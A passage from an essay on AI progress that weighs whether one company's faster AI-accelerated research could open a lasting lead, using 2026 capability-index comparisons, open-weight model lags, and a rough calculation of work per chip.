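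Copying helps most when it is fast. A six-month delay hardly mattered at the earlier pace of progress, but at ten times that pace it leaves the follower the equivalent of five years behind. This estimate also assumes that the follower has enough chips to use what it copies.

A tenfold speed-up is far more than anyone has measured, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about twofold. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace and no other company could copy the speed-up, a four-month lead would grow to 16 months after a year.

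### The gaps in 2026

The leading companies were much closer than that this spring. Epoch AI gives these scores on its Capabilities Index for models that came out between February and April:

| Developer | Model | Release date | ECI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
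| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8 | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 came out eight weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored almost the same. The ranges for the top four models overlap so much that their order is uncertain. The top models were still close in November, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's best roughly tied.

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and anyone with suitable computers can use them. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months and 7 points.

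Other measurements suggest the true lag is longer. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in these capabilities at six to seven months. According to *How far behind are open models*, the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, so a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight.

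We also can't infer from a lag how long catching up will take. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. If progress became ten times as fast everywhere and open models stayed four months behind, their present gap of 8 ECI points would grow to about 80.

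These comparisons leave out most unreleased models, so one company could have a hidden lead. But unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, so neither company seems to have been far ahead in that kind of work. So far, faster research at Anthropic hasn't produced the growing lead we would expect if only one company had the speed-up and others couldn't copy the results.

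### Specialists with AI of their own

Human specialists will use AI too, and by the time the AI in the original argument exists, their tools will be nearly as advanced. The argument instead compares that AI with specialists as they are today. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Ramez Naam, who, like Glen Weyl, thinks organisations can already be superintelligent. Naam's example is the chip maker Intel, whose engineers used computers to design faster chips, which then made their own computers faster. Despite this feedback, Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

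Intel is an imperfect comparison because it had to recruit and train human engineers, whereas a company whose AI could do all the research would need only more computing power. But Naam's example still shows that the AI would be competing with everyone else using the best tools they can get.

How much the people would add is less clear. Evans and colleagues expect teams of humans and AI, which they call "centaurs", to do much of the world's work. People contribute a lot now, since OpenAI's agents still often need help with longer tasks. Yudkowsky expected this to change. He argued that an AI that thinks thousands of times as fast as a person wouldn't spend what feels like a year explaining a problem in return for a slow and probably wrong answer. If he is right, one company's AI will eventually be competing with everybody else's AI.

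Suppose the company owns a fifth of the world's AI computing power, people add little, and the work of different AIs adds up. To do more work than everyone else combined, the company must get more than four times as much work from each chip as they do. If this efficiency doubles with every 4.5 months of progress, the rate Chan and colleagues assumed for training, then by this rough calculation the company would need a lead of more than nine months.

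| Lead, in months of progress | Work per chip, compared with everyone else | Company's output, compared with everyone else's combined |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 times | 0.46 times |
| 10 | 4.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 40 | about 470 times | about 120 times |

With a four-month lead at today's pace, the company would do less than half as much work as the rest of the world. If research became ten times as fast, a lead of one calendar month would let it overtake everyone else, and four months would be overwhelming. This is the strongest argument that one AI could outthink all the specialists even if they had AI too. It depends on a large and lasting speed-up, and on the company keeping its best methods to itself for at least a month.

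The company would also have to stop selling much of its computing power. When a biologist pays to use the company's model, the output contributes to the biologist's work, so it belongs on the specialists' side of the comparison. A company that kept all its chips for its own research would need another way to pay for them.
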